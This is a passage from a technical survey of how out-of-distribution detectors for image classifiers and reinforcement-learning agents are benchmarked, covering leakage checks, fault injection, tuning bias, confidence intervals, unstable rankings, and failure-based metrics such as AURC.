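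A second check, which was more reliable, is to refit the detector without the suspect class, without changing the network, and compare the two AUROCs. This takes minutes, and a large increase shows that the class was in the fitting data. In the deliberate leaks, the best unsupervised AUROC was between 0.25 and 0.78 with the class included and between 0.81 and 1.00 without it. The higher figure still isn't a fair result for the detector, since the network has already learned the class. A fair result requires retraining the network without that class.

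Balachandran also applied the rule to 24 standard pairs of image datasets, such as CIFAR-10 against house numbers. It flagged only the difficult CIFAR-100 pair again, so this kind of leak seems to be a risk of holding out classes rather than of taking outliers from another dataset.

### Held-out classes that overlap the ordinary ones

A class that was absent from training can also score as ordinary. *Testing the Test* (Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues, 2026) studied detectors that learn from nine unlabelled classes and must flag the tenth. If the tenth class lies in the middle of the others, as cars might among trucks and ships, its images can be closer to the bulk of the training data than many ordinary images are. Its AUROC then falls below 0.5, even without a leak.

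Reversing the scores would help with that class and hurt with others. On raw pixels, the same detector with the same settings had AUROCs well above 0.5 for some held-out CIFAR-10 classes and well below 0.5 for others. The developer can't choose the better direction without knowing which class will turn up, and novelty detectors are used when that isn't known. The support vector machine in the heart-rate example had the same problem.

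Ascárate and colleagues propose checking for overlap before trusting such a test. For each image i, find its k nearest neighbours in the space the detector uses and compute the share that have a different label:

ℓ(i) = (1/k) Σⱼ 1(yⱼ ≠ yᵢ), over the k nearest neighbours j

If three of a cat's ten nearest neighbours are cats, its value is 0.7. The neighbourhood-leakage index is the average of this value over all images. The index is 0 if every class forms a separate cluster and about 0.9 if ten equal classes are mixed at random. "Leakage" here means that classes overlap in space, not that the training data contains outliers.

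They compared the index with how often detectors failed, averaged over three standard methods. Each method ran on raw pixels and on the codes from an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild images. Direction instability is one minus the share of classes for which the more common score direction works better. Classes within 0.05 of chance count for neither direction.

| Dataset | Input | Leakage index | Share of classes with AUROC below 0.5 | Direction instability |
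|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Pixels | 0.24 | 3% | 0.10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Codes | 0.23 | 23% | 0.30 |
| CIFAR-10 | Pixels | 0.76 | 43% | 0.50 |
| CIFAR-10 | Codes | 0.79 | 50% | 0.50 |
| Imagenette (ten ImageNet classes) | Pixels | 0.78 | 43% | 0.63 |
| Imagenette | Codes | 0.84 | 50% | 0.63 |

High leakage and unstable direction occur together here, but six rows from three datasets are weak evidence. The comparison is between one easy dataset and two hard ones, which differ in many ways besides overlap. Within Fashion-MNIST, the codes have slightly lower leakage than the pixels but many more failures, so the index ranks them in the wrong order.

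The failure also depends on the features. Pixels and simple codes separate the CIFAR-10 classes badly, but a trained network's features separate them much better. All 90 of CSI's one-class results were above 50%, and Ahmed and Courville's softmax scores beat chance for every held-out CIFAR-10 class. Ascárate and colleagues accept that such tests can be valid, and recommend reporting the index and the direction instability alongside the AUROC. This seems worthwhile, particularly for detectors that learn without labels.

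The index can't replace the check for leaked training data. Balachandran computed a version of it for the 52 tests described above and found an average of 0.087 for leaked classes and 0.094 for clean ones, so it separated them no better than guessing. A leaked class can form a separate cluster, with few neighbours from other classes, even though the detector learned it as normal. An evaluator who gets an AUROC below 0.5 therefore has to run both checks, because a leak calls for retraining without the class, while overlap calls for better features.

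### Controlling difficulty, frequency and clustering

Holding out a class leaves a lot to luck. The evaluator gets whatever difficulty the class happens to have, and a prevalence fixed by the number of classes. Emmott, Dietterich and colleagues (2013), in *Systematic Construction of Anomaly Detection Benchmarks from Real Data*, turned such properties into settings. They took public classification datasets, declared some classes ordinary and others anomalous, and drew many test sets with chosen properties. They began with three properties and added irrelevant features in *A Meta-Analysis of the Anomaly Detection Problem* (2015):

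- **Difficulty.** A classifier trained with all the labels estimates how likely each anomaly is to be ordinary. Choosing anomalies with high estimates makes a harder test.
- **Frequency.** This is the share of anomalies in the data. Many of these detectors learn from unlabelled data that includes the anomalies, so a larger share makes anomalies look more normal.
- **Clustering.** Anomalies can be scattered or bunched together. If twenty of them form a tight bunch, a detector that measures the distance to the tenth-nearest neighbour will find a small distance for each and miss them all.
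- **Irrelevant features.** Extra columns of noise add to the distance between any two points and obscure the columns that matter.

The source dataset and the frequency of anomalies affected performance most, followed by the choice of detector. A comparison of detectors on two or three datasets may therefore reveal more about the datasets than about the detectors. A held-out-class test on CIFAR-10 also sets the frequency of anomalies at 10% by accident, even though frequency strongly affects the result.

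This method, like the C-OOD framework for ImageNet, uses a model to determine difficulty, so labelling errors are likely to collect in the hardest test sets.

### Injecting faults into an agent's experience

Injected faults give the evaluator even more control. Mittag and colleagues use them to test detectors for reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error to choose actions. Their example is LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft with eight readings, such as position, speed and tilt. The agent can do nothing or fire one of three engines. Each run lasts up to 500 steps, and the fault starts at step 166.

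They tested eight detectors on nine faults. The table gives the best AUROC for each fault.

| Fault | Effect | Best detector | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Random errors in every reading | Window statistics | 0.999 |
| Sensor dropout | Readings that fall to zero at random | Window statistics | 0.998 |
| Broken correlation | Readings shuffled in time | Window statistics | 0.999 |
| Regime switch | Readings with a new average and a wider spread | Density | 0.997 |
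| Delay | Readings up to ten steps old | Next-state prediction | 0.697 |
| Stuck engine control | One action repeated whatever the agent chooses | Density | 0.919 |
| Scaled dynamics | Larger movements at every step | Next-state prediction | 0.927 |
| Gradual drift | Movements that grow over 200 steps | Next-state prediction | 0.869 |
| Action-dependent dynamics | Larger movements only when the main engine fires | Next-state prediction | 0.636 |

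Window statistics summarise the last few readings, density measures how common the current state was in fault-free runs, and next-state prediction compares each new state with a forecast based on the previous state and action. The delay is hard to find because each late reading has a normal value and only its timing is wrong.

Mittag and colleagues add the five sensor faults to recordings of finished flights. They have to apply the other four faults during the flight, because a stuck engine changes where the spacecraft goes and therefore everything the agent sees and does next. A real sensor fault would also change the flight, since the agent would act on the bad readings. The first five rows therefore show only how visible a fault is in the readings before it affects the flight.

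### Why the comparison must match in time

Scoring a detector by comparing the steps after step 166 with the steps before it can be misleading here, because a landing changes as it proceeds, with or without a fault. A detector that used the step number as its outlier score would have an AUROC of 1.0 on a flight with nothing wrong, since every later step would score higher than every earlier one.

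Mittag and colleagues measured this effect by labelling the later steps of fault-free flights as anomalous. The AUROC should have been 0.5, but six of the eight detectors scored between 0.64 and 0.81. The worst was a detector that measures how quickly similar flight paths move apart.

They correct for this by comparing each step after the fault with the same step of a fault-free flight that starts from the same random seed. The step-number detector would then tie on every matched pair and score 0.5. Averaged over the nine faults, this comparison lowered the flight-path detector's score from 0.901 to 0.539, but lowered the score for next-state prediction only from 0.935 to 0.874. Without the correction, the flight-path detector would have looked nearly as good as the best one, even though it mostly detected how much time had passed in the flight.

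Matching faulty and fault-free flights by time doesn't ensure that the spacecraft is in the same state in both. Soon after an engine sticks, the faulty flight reaches positions that the fault-free flight never does, and a density detector can flag them as unusual. This is useful as an alarm, but Mittag and colleagues warn against treating it as a diagnosis of the engine.

A high AUROC also doesn't guarantee a prompt alarm. Next-state prediction had the best average AUROC but took an average of 272 steps, out of a possible 334, to raise an alarm. Window statistics had an average AUROC of 0.839 and took 49 steps. These delays reflect the detectors' threshold rules as well as their scores. Next-state prediction set its threshold at the highest score seen in fault-free validation data, while window statistics used a different rule.

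AUROC also depends on how severe a fault the evaluator chooses. For scaled dynamics, the AUROC of next-state prediction rose from 0.608 when movements were 15% larger to 0.927 when they were 120% larger. An AUROC for "detecting changed dynamics" therefore means little without the size of the change. All these results come from one simulated task with one trained agent and twenty flights per fault, so the ranking of detectors may not carry over to other systems. The problem of time, however, applies to any test in which the outliers come later than the ordinary inputs.

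### Construction methods compared

The table sets these methods beside the ones from earlier sections.

| Method | What it controls | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Borrow another dataset | Little, though anyone can repeat the test exactly | Shared classes, resizing traces and differences in style |
| Check a borrowed set by hand | Known objects among the outliers | Differences in style remain, and the work is slow |
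| Select outliers that a model finds hard | Difficulty | Bias against the selecting model, and contamination that looks like difficulty |
| Collect outliers from a dataset's own labelling errors | Source and processing | Only outliers that people confuse with known classes |
| Hold out each class in turn | Source and processing | Leaks into training, overlap with ordinary classes, clues in the background, and many training runs |
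| Treat one class as ordinary | Source and processing | An unrealistic mix of outliers, and averages that hide hard pairs |
| Sample anomalies from classification data | Difficulty, frequency, clustering and irrelevant features | Difficulty depends on a model's judgement, and results vary greatly with the source dataset |
| Inject faults | Type, severity and starting time | Only faults that someone thought of, and false success if the comparison data don't match in time |

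## Running the comparison and judging what it says about use

Every choice that a developer makes after seeing the test outliers can raise a detector's score without improving the detector. A fair comparison therefore takes its steps in this order:

1. Fix the classifier, and run every detector on the same trained network unless a detector needs training of its own.
2. Set aside some ordinary inputs and outliers for tuning, and keep their classes of outlier out of the test set.
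3. Choose each detector's settings on the tuning data. Set its threshold on the ordinary tuning inputs, at a false-alarm rate that the application can tolerate.
4. Score the test inputs once.
5. Estimate how much the results could vary by chance.
6. Report each outlier set separately before computing any average.

The OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark of Zhang and colleagues takes most of these precautions. It compares nearly 40 methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet-1k and a 200-class subset of ImageNet. For CIFAR-10, it reserves 1,000 of the 10,000 test images for tuning, along with 1,000 outliers from 20 Tiny ImageNet classes that are left out of the test. But Tiny ImageNet also supplies one of the test sets, so a setting that relies on how its images look would do well in both tuning and testing.

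### Tuning on the test outliers

ODIN's performance can depend heavily on tuning. The method divides the classifier's logits by a temperature T before computing the softmax, and shifts every pixel by a small amount ε in whichever direction raises the top probability. Liang and colleagues found that both changes widen the gap between ordinary images and outliers when T and ε suit the data.

They tried ten temperatures and 21 values of ε. For each outlier set, they kept the combination with the lowest miss rate on 1,000 images from that set and tested it on the rest. The tuning and test images were different but came from the same source, so the settings already suited the outliers in each test.

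Liang and colleagues also measured the effect of taking the tuning outliers from another set. The table gives miss rates for a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10 at the threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary images.

| Test outliers | Softmax baseline | ODIN, tuned on the same set | ODIN, tuned on cropped LSUN | ODIN, tuned on resized Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet, cropped | 34.7% | 4.3% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
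| Tiny ImageNet, resized | 40.7% | 7.5% | 14.9% | 7.5% |
| LSUN, cropped | 39.3% | 8.1% | 8.1% | 13.8% |
| LSUN, resized | 33.6% | 4.8% | 10.4% | 4.8% |
| iSUN, resized | 37.2% | 6.3% | 12.6% | 6.3% |

They concluded that the choice of tuning outliers appears to be unimportant, which is fair if the only question is whether ODIN beats the baseline on this network. But tuning on cropped LSUN roughly doubled the miss rate on the three resized sets, enough to change ODIN's rank among good detectors. On a second network, a Wide ResNet, the baseline missed 35.0% of cropped LSUN. ODIN missed 21.8% when tuned on that same set and 31.3% when tuned on resized Tiny ImageNet, so most of its advantage disappeared.

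In OpenOOD v1.5, where every method gets the same tuning outliers, ODIN did worse than the softmax baseline on CIFAR-10. ODIN's average AUROC was 82.9% on near outliers and 88.0% on far ones, compared with 88.0% and 90.7% for the baseline. The networks and outlier sets also changed, so tuning may not explain the whole reversal.

Tuning a detector on the test images adds a boost from luck to its score. Suppose a developer tries 20 settings that all have a true miss rate of 10%, and measures each on 655 outliers. Each measurement has a standard error of 1.2 points, so if the errors are independent, the setting with the lowest measured miss rate will look about 2.2 points better than it is. Settings of one detector tend to err on the same images, which makes the boost smaller, but it still favors the detector with more settings to try.

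### Detectors that learn from example outliers

Some detectors train on outliers as well. Outlier Exposure, which Hendrycks and colleagues introduced in 2018, adds a second term to the classifier's training loss:

loss = average of [−log p_y(x)] over ordinary inputs + α · average of [−(1/K) Σₖ log pₖ(x′)] over example outliers

Here y is the right class of x, K is the number of classes, and α weights the second term. That term is smallest when the network spreads its probability evenly over the classes. With ten classes, an even spread gives 2.30, while 91% on one class and 1% on each of the others gives 4.15. Training therefore lowers the top probability on the example outliers, in the hope that it will also fall on other kinds of outliers.

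Testing this hope requires example outliers that share no classes with the test outliers. For the CIFAR datasets, Zhang and colleagues took the 800 ImageNet-1k classes that are not in Tiny ImageNet and removed 203 related to CIFAR classes, leaving 597 for training. For the 200-class ImageNet benchmark, they used the other 800 classes. The table gives average AUROCs.

| Ordinary data | Test outliers | Softmax baseline | Outlier Exposure |
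|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 88.0% | 94.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 80.3% | 88.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 77.8% | 81.4% |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | Near | 83.3% | 84.8% |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | Far | 90.1% | 89.0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that training on example outliers helps mainly when the test outliers resemble them. The large gain on CIFAR-100's near outliers fits this, because one of the two near sets is Tiny ImageNet, whose images come from the same collection as the examples. On CIFAR-10's far outliers, LogitNorm, which trains without outliers, reached 96.7% and beat Outlier Exposure.

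A small experiment by Li and colleagues shows the same dependence. They trained a network on two CIFAR-100 classes, keyboards and porcupines, and a third "outlier" class of cups and skyscrapers. The network detected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, as outliers. It did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups or skyscrapers.

If the examples and the test outliers share classes, the test becomes ordinary supervised classification. Zhang and colleagues, several of whom worked on the 2022 version of OpenOOD, acknowledge that it had this fault. A score from such a test predicts performance only on the kinds of outliers that the developer already has pictures of.

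Outlier Exposure can also reduce the classifier's accuracy. When Li and colleagues applied it to a CIFAR-10 network, detection improved on most outlier sets (though not on handwritten digits), but accuracy on ordinary images with covariate shift fell by more than 10%. Comparisons should therefore report the classifier's accuracy alongside the detection AUROC, which doesn't measure this drop.

### Sampling error

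A miss rate m measured on n independent outliers has a standard error of √(m(1 − m)/n). This is largest when m is one half, so it is never more than 1/(2√n). For the 655 images of Fi-ImageNet-1k, the standard error is at most about 2 percentage points, so the 95% interval extends at most about 4 points either way.

The threshold also adds uncertainty. If a developer sets it to accept 95% of 1,000 ordinary inputs, the true false-alarm rate has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points around the intended 5%. If each extra point of false alarms near the threshold lowers the miss rate by three points, the threshold contributes 2.1 points to the standard error of the miss rate. The total standard error is then about 2.8 points with n = 655 outliers. Using 10,000 ordinary inputs to set the threshold would reduce it to 2.1.

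Very low counts need a different calculation. Detector B raised no false alarms on ten ordinary inputs when it caught 80% of outliers. If its true false-alarm rate is F, the chance of seeing none in ten is (1 − F)¹⁰. This chance falls to 5% when F is 26%, so the one-sided 95% upper limit on F is 26%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, a developer would need 299 ordinary inputs with no false alarms, and to show that it is below 0.1%, about 3,000.

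These formulas treat every image as independent, which is wrong if the outliers come from a few classes. For NINCO's 5,879 images, they give a standard error of at most 0.65 points. But the Mahalanobis detector's miss rate on NINCO ranged from zero for one class to 98% for another. If miss rates vary between classes with a standard deviation of 30 points, using the average over 64 classes to estimate the miss rate for outlier classes in general gives a standard error of 3.75 points. A developer whose detector will receive images from new classes should use the larger figure.

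### Intervals for AUROC

The bootstrap gives a confidence interval for almost any measure. The evaluator resamples the test outliers with replacement, keeping the set the same size, does the same for the ordinary inputs, and recomputes the AUROC. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the values form the interval. If the outliers fall into classes, the evaluator can resample whole classes instead of single images.

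DeLong's method, from 1988, gets a standard error from a formula. For each outlier, compute the share of ordinary inputs that score below it, and call it vᵢ. For each ordinary input, compute the share of outliers that score above it, and call it wⱼ. With m outliers and n ordinary inputs,

standard error = √[variance of the vᵢ / m + variance of the wⱼ / n]

Detector A's five outliers have values of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1 and 1, with a variance of 0.017. Its ten ordinary inputs have seven values of 1 and one each of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, with a variance of 0.046. The standard error is √(0.017/5 + 0.046/10), or 0.09. Detector B has the same AUROC of 0.88 but a standard error of 0.12, because its result depends heavily on one badly ranked outlier. Adding and subtracting two standard errors would take both intervals past 1, which suggests these test sets are too small for the formula. With 10,000 images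 on each side and an AUROC of 0.9, the standard error is less than 0.005.

Two detectors usually run on the same images, so the evaluator should calculate the uncertainty of the difference directly. Suppose one detector catches 30 of 655 outliers that the other misses, and misses 10 that the other catches. Their miss rates differ by 3.1 points. The detectors agree on the remaining 615 outliers, so only these 40 affect the difference. Its standard error is 1.0 points, which makes the difference clear. Treating the two rates as independent would give a standard error of about 2.6 points if both are near 65%. For AUROC, the evaluator can score both detectors on each bootstrap sample and record the difference.

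### Variation between training runs

Larger test sets don't remove the variation between training runs. The same network trained again from a different random start will learn somewhat different features, so the detectors will get different scores. Zhang and colleagues trained their CIFAR networks three times. On CIFAR-10's near outliers, the standard deviation of the AUROC across runs was 0.25 points for the softmax baseline, 1.85 for ODIN, 2.4 for the Mahalanobis detector and 4.8 for the Gram-matrix detector.

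The two best methods there that train without outliers scored 92.7% and 92.3%, with standard deviations of 0.27 and 0.08. Three runs are too few to settle which is better or to measure the spread, since the true standard deviation could be about half the measured value or six times as large. For ImageNet-1k, where training takes a lot of computation, Zhang and colleagues gave a single result for each method, so readers can't tell how much of a small difference comes from the particular network.

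### Rankings that change with the test

Even with perfect precision, which detector is best would depend on the datasets. In *No True State-of-the-Art?*, Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) ran three standard detectors on 16 pairs of ordinary and outlier data, with the same training procedure and no tuning on outliers. They then repeated the test with 10% of the training data.

| Comparison | Wins, full training data | Wins, 10% of the data |
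|---|---|---|
| ODIN over softmax | 14 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| Mahalanobis over softmax | 14 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| Mahalanobis over ODIN | 12 of 16 | 3 of 16 |

Tajwar and colleagues attribute the Mahalanobis detector's worse results to its covariance matrix, which takes a lot of data to estimate. They also built two two-dimensional artificial datasets to show that the inconsistency is not due only to implementation. In the first, the outliers lie far from both ordinary classes and from the boundary between them. The softmax score gets an AUROC of 0%, because confidence rises with distance from the boundary, while a nearest-neighbour distance gets 100%. In the second, the outliers lie close to the boundary, and a few stray ordinary points lie close to the outliers. The softmax score gets 100% on this dataset, and the nearest-neighbour distance gets 32.5%.

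OpenOOD v1.5 found similar reversals on real images. In the table, nearest neighbours measures the distance to the closest training features, relative Mahalanobis is the variant discussed earlier with NINCO, and ASH removes the network's smaller internal activations and rescales the rest.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-1k, near | ImageNet-1k, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 88.0% | 90.7% | 76.0% | 85.2% |
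| Nearest neighbours | 90.6% | 93.0% | 71.1% | 90.2% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.8% | 92.2% | 77.0% | 86.4% |
| ASH | 75.3% | 78.5% | 78.2% | 95.7% |

ASH is the best of these four on ImageNet and by far the worst on CIFAR-10. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the ImageNet network, a ResNet-50, with a vision transformer, ASH did much worse and relative Mahalanobis did better.

Later studies have tried to explain these changes. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) compared detectors on two kinds of network, several training methods and four ordinary datasets. They ranked the detectors by the errors left among accepted inputs instead of by AUROC. Their tests identify a group of detectors that are statistically indistinguishable from the best one, and reporting that group is more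 honest than naming one winner by a fraction of a point. On convolutional networks, scores based on the margin between the top classes led for near outliers, and scores based on the geometry of the features caught up as the outliers became more distant. On fine-tuned vision transformers, the leading group was mostly detectors that measure how badly a low-dimensional model of the features reconstructs an input.

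They connect these differences to neural collapse, the tendency of a well-trained classifier to bunch each class's features tightly around the class average. Detectors that use class averages or class boundaries did better when collapse was stronger. Using eight measurements of collapse and no outliers, they predicted a shortlist of good detectors for a new network. The best detector on the shortlist had an average shortfall from the ideal choice 55% to 80% smaller than that of the strongest fixed detector. However, a developer would still have to pick one from the shortlist, and the test went from one convolutional network to another, so it doesn't show that the prediction works for transformers.

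The best detector can depend on how a network was trained, even when the architecture stays the same. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite a study by Krumpl and colleagues that tested 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks trained in different ways and found that no detector was best for every training recipe. A published ranking is therefore useful for choosing a few top detectors to try on one's own network, but it is a weak reason to adopt the first.

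### What an average assumes

Papers often summarise a detector by its average AUROC over several outlier sets. This average equals the AUROC against a mixture in which every set supplies the same share of outliers. Relying on it therefore means assuming that outliers from each set are equally common in use and equally bad to miss.

The ImageNet figures above show how much these assumptions can matter, though none of the weights used here comes from an application. Weighting the near and far groups equally gives relative Mahalanobis 81.7% and nearest neighbours 80.6%. Averaging over all five datasets, two near and three far, gives 82.6% and 82.5%, practically a tie. If only one outlier in five were near, nearest neighbours would lead by 86.4% to 84.5%.

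An average also depends on which outlier sets the researchers choose. Yang and colleagues complained in 2022 that some methods were reported only on datasets where they did well. Publishing the result for each set lets readers apply their own weights and see the worst case.

### Whether the detector catches the classifier's errors

All of these comparisons measure whether a detector separates outliers from ordinary inputs, but most developers want to stop the classifier from giving wrong answers. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, point out that papers on outlier detection usually state this aim but then test how well the detector separates outliers. The usual test even rewards a detector for accepting an ordinary image that the classifier has labelled wrongly, because the image counts as ordinary whether or not its label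 is correct.

One version of OpenOOD v1.5 adds corrupted, restyled and newly collected photographs of known classes to the ordinary ImageNet images. The classifier's accuracy falls from 76% to 54% on this wider set. Flagging an added photograph counts as a false alarm, even when the classifier mislabels it. Most detectors lose more than 10 points of AUROC on near outliers.

Jaeger and colleagues propose judging detectors by the classifier's failures. Their main measure is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which is the error rate among accepted inputs, averaged over all thresholds. Suppose five inputs are ranked from lowest to highest outlier score. The classifier is right about the first, second and fourth and wrong about the third, and the fifth is an outlier, which also counts as a failure. As the detector accepts one more input at a time, the error rate is 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and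 2/5. The average is 0.20, and lower is better. A perfect ranking would put both failures last but still score 0.13, because failures count once the detector accepts them.

The AURC combines the classifier and the detector in one number because some detectors change the classifier. A change that makes the classifier less accurate can add failures that are easy to spot, which would raise an AUROC for failures even though the system had become worse. The AURC is less likely to improve in this case, but like precision, it depends on the share of outliers in the test. When Jaeger and colleagues used the AURC to compare methods from several fields, the softmax baseline did best overall.

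Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), who work on safety-critical systems, reach a similar position in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. They want a monitor to flag the inputs a model gets wrong, which they call outside its scope, and they warn that very good results on outliers can give a false impression of safety. Later work on monitors has taken up the idea. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) defines a good monitor as one that rejects wrong predictions and accepts right ones, wherever the inputs come from. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which applies monitors to camera-based aircraft landing, calls outlier detection at best a rough proxy for a model's errors.

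### A higher AUROC with more undetected errors

A hypothetical example shows how the two aims can conflict. A classifier receives 50 outliers and 1,000 ordinary inputs, and it labels 900 of the ordinary inputs correctly and 100 wrongly. Detectors C and D each score every input as either high or low and flag those that score high. Each flags 100 of the 1,000 ordinary inputs, but C finds more of the outliers and D finds more of the classifier's mistakes.

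| | Detector C | Detector D |
|---|---|---|
| Outliers flagged, of 50 | 45 | 35 |
| Wrongly labelled ordinary inputs flagged, of 100 | 10 | 60 |
| Correctly labelled ordinary inputs flagged, of 900 | 90 | 40 |
| AUROC for outliers | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| AUROC for all failures | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Undetected errors | 95 | 55 |

When a detector gives only two distinct scores and ties count half, its AUROC is the average of its recall and one minus its false-alarm rate. For outliers, this is (0.9 + 0.9)/2 = 0.9 for C and (0.7 + 0.9)/2 = 0.8 for D. C would easily win the usual comparison, but it lets through 5 outliers and 90 mistakes on ordinary inputs, while D lets through 15 outliers and 40 mistakes. C also flags more than twice as many correct answers as D.

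Jaeger and colleagues suggest leaving wrongly labelled ordinary inputs out of a test on new classes, so that flagging them doesn't affect a detector's score. D's AUROC for outliers would then rise to 0.83, while C's would stay at 0.90. The test would be fairer but would still favour C, because it measures only how well a detector finds new classes.

### The case for testing on outliers

A defender of outlier tests can reply that accepting an outlier is always an error because an outlier has no correct label. Followers of Guérin and colleagues stress that a model can handle some unfamiliar inputs well, but the defender can answer that those inputs must have only covariate shift and that most researchers would not call them outliers.

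The reply is correct, so every missed outlier counts as an undetected error, but outliers don't necessarily make up most of those errors. If 1 input in 100 is an outlier and the classifier misclassifies 5% of the rest, then 10,000 inputs contain 100 outliers and 495 other mistakes. At that error rate, detector C leaves fewer undetected errors than D only if outliers make up more than a ninth of all inputs.

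With the original 50 outliers, C becomes the better choice if a missed outlier does more than five times as much harm as an ordinary mistake. That could easily be true of a disease the classifier has never seen, since confusing two known diseases may at least lead to a related treatment. Outlier tests are also the right choice when a flag leads to something other than abstaining, such as a search for new species. Unlike failure labels, outlier labels don't depend on the classifier, so they stay the same when someone retrains the network.

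The two aims overlap in practice. Liang and colleagues found that a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10 was about 98.5% accurate on the 80% of test images that ODIN scored as most ordinary, and about 82% accurate on the rest. Around three-quarters of the classifier's mistakes were therefore in the 20% of images that ODIN scored as most like outliers.

### The objection to the methods themselves

Li and colleagues agree that detectors should target outliers but deny that the usual ones do. They object that softmax scores measure doubt between known classes. ImageNet provides a clear example, since many of its photographs show several known objects and classifiers are rightly unsure which label to give. When Li and colleagues used only such photographs as the ordinary images, the AUROC against ImageNet-OOD was about 60%.

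Detectors based on feature distances have a different problem, because the network may never have learned the features that would separate an outlier. To measure how much this limits detection, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on labelled features of both inliers and outliers. Even with the largest DINOv2 model, its AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was more than 5% below perfect. They call this error irreducible, which is too strong, since a nonlinear classifier or earlier layers of the network might reduce it. The practical detectors scored well below the linear classifier. Much of the gap came from irrelevant features, and the features that worked best for one outlier set often worked badly for another.

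The objection also applies to density models. Suppose ordinary inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and outliers follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A model that fits the ordinary data perfectly rates −2 and 2 as equally unusual, and its AUROC is 0.86. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left, ranks larger values as more unusual and gets 0.92. The more accurate model of the training data detects these outliers less well because the best score also depends on where the outliers lie.

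This argument shows that no detector can be right for every possible outlier. It also explains why rankings change so much from one test to the next, and why the choice of outliers needs as much justification as the choice of detector. The scores still have some use, and several detectors exceed 95% on carefully checked sets.

### A reporting checklist

- The classifier, its training and pretraining data, and its accuracy on ordinary inputs with and without covariate shift
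- The source, size and processing of each outlier set, and how someone checked it for known classes
- The score of a simple baseline that uses only pixel statistics
- Any outliers that served for training or tuning, and whether they share classes or a source with the test outliers
- The final settings, and how many combinations the developer tried
- Which class is positive, and which data set the threshold
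- For each outlier set, the AUROC, recall and false-alarm rate, with intervals
- Precision at the prevalence expected in use
- The number of training runs, the spread between them, and which detectors the results cannot separate
- The weights behind any average, and the result on the worst set
- Undetected errors at the chosen threshold, with missed outliers and mistakes on ordinary inputs counted separately, and the number of correct answers flagged
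- The score of every test input, so that readers can compute whatever else they need
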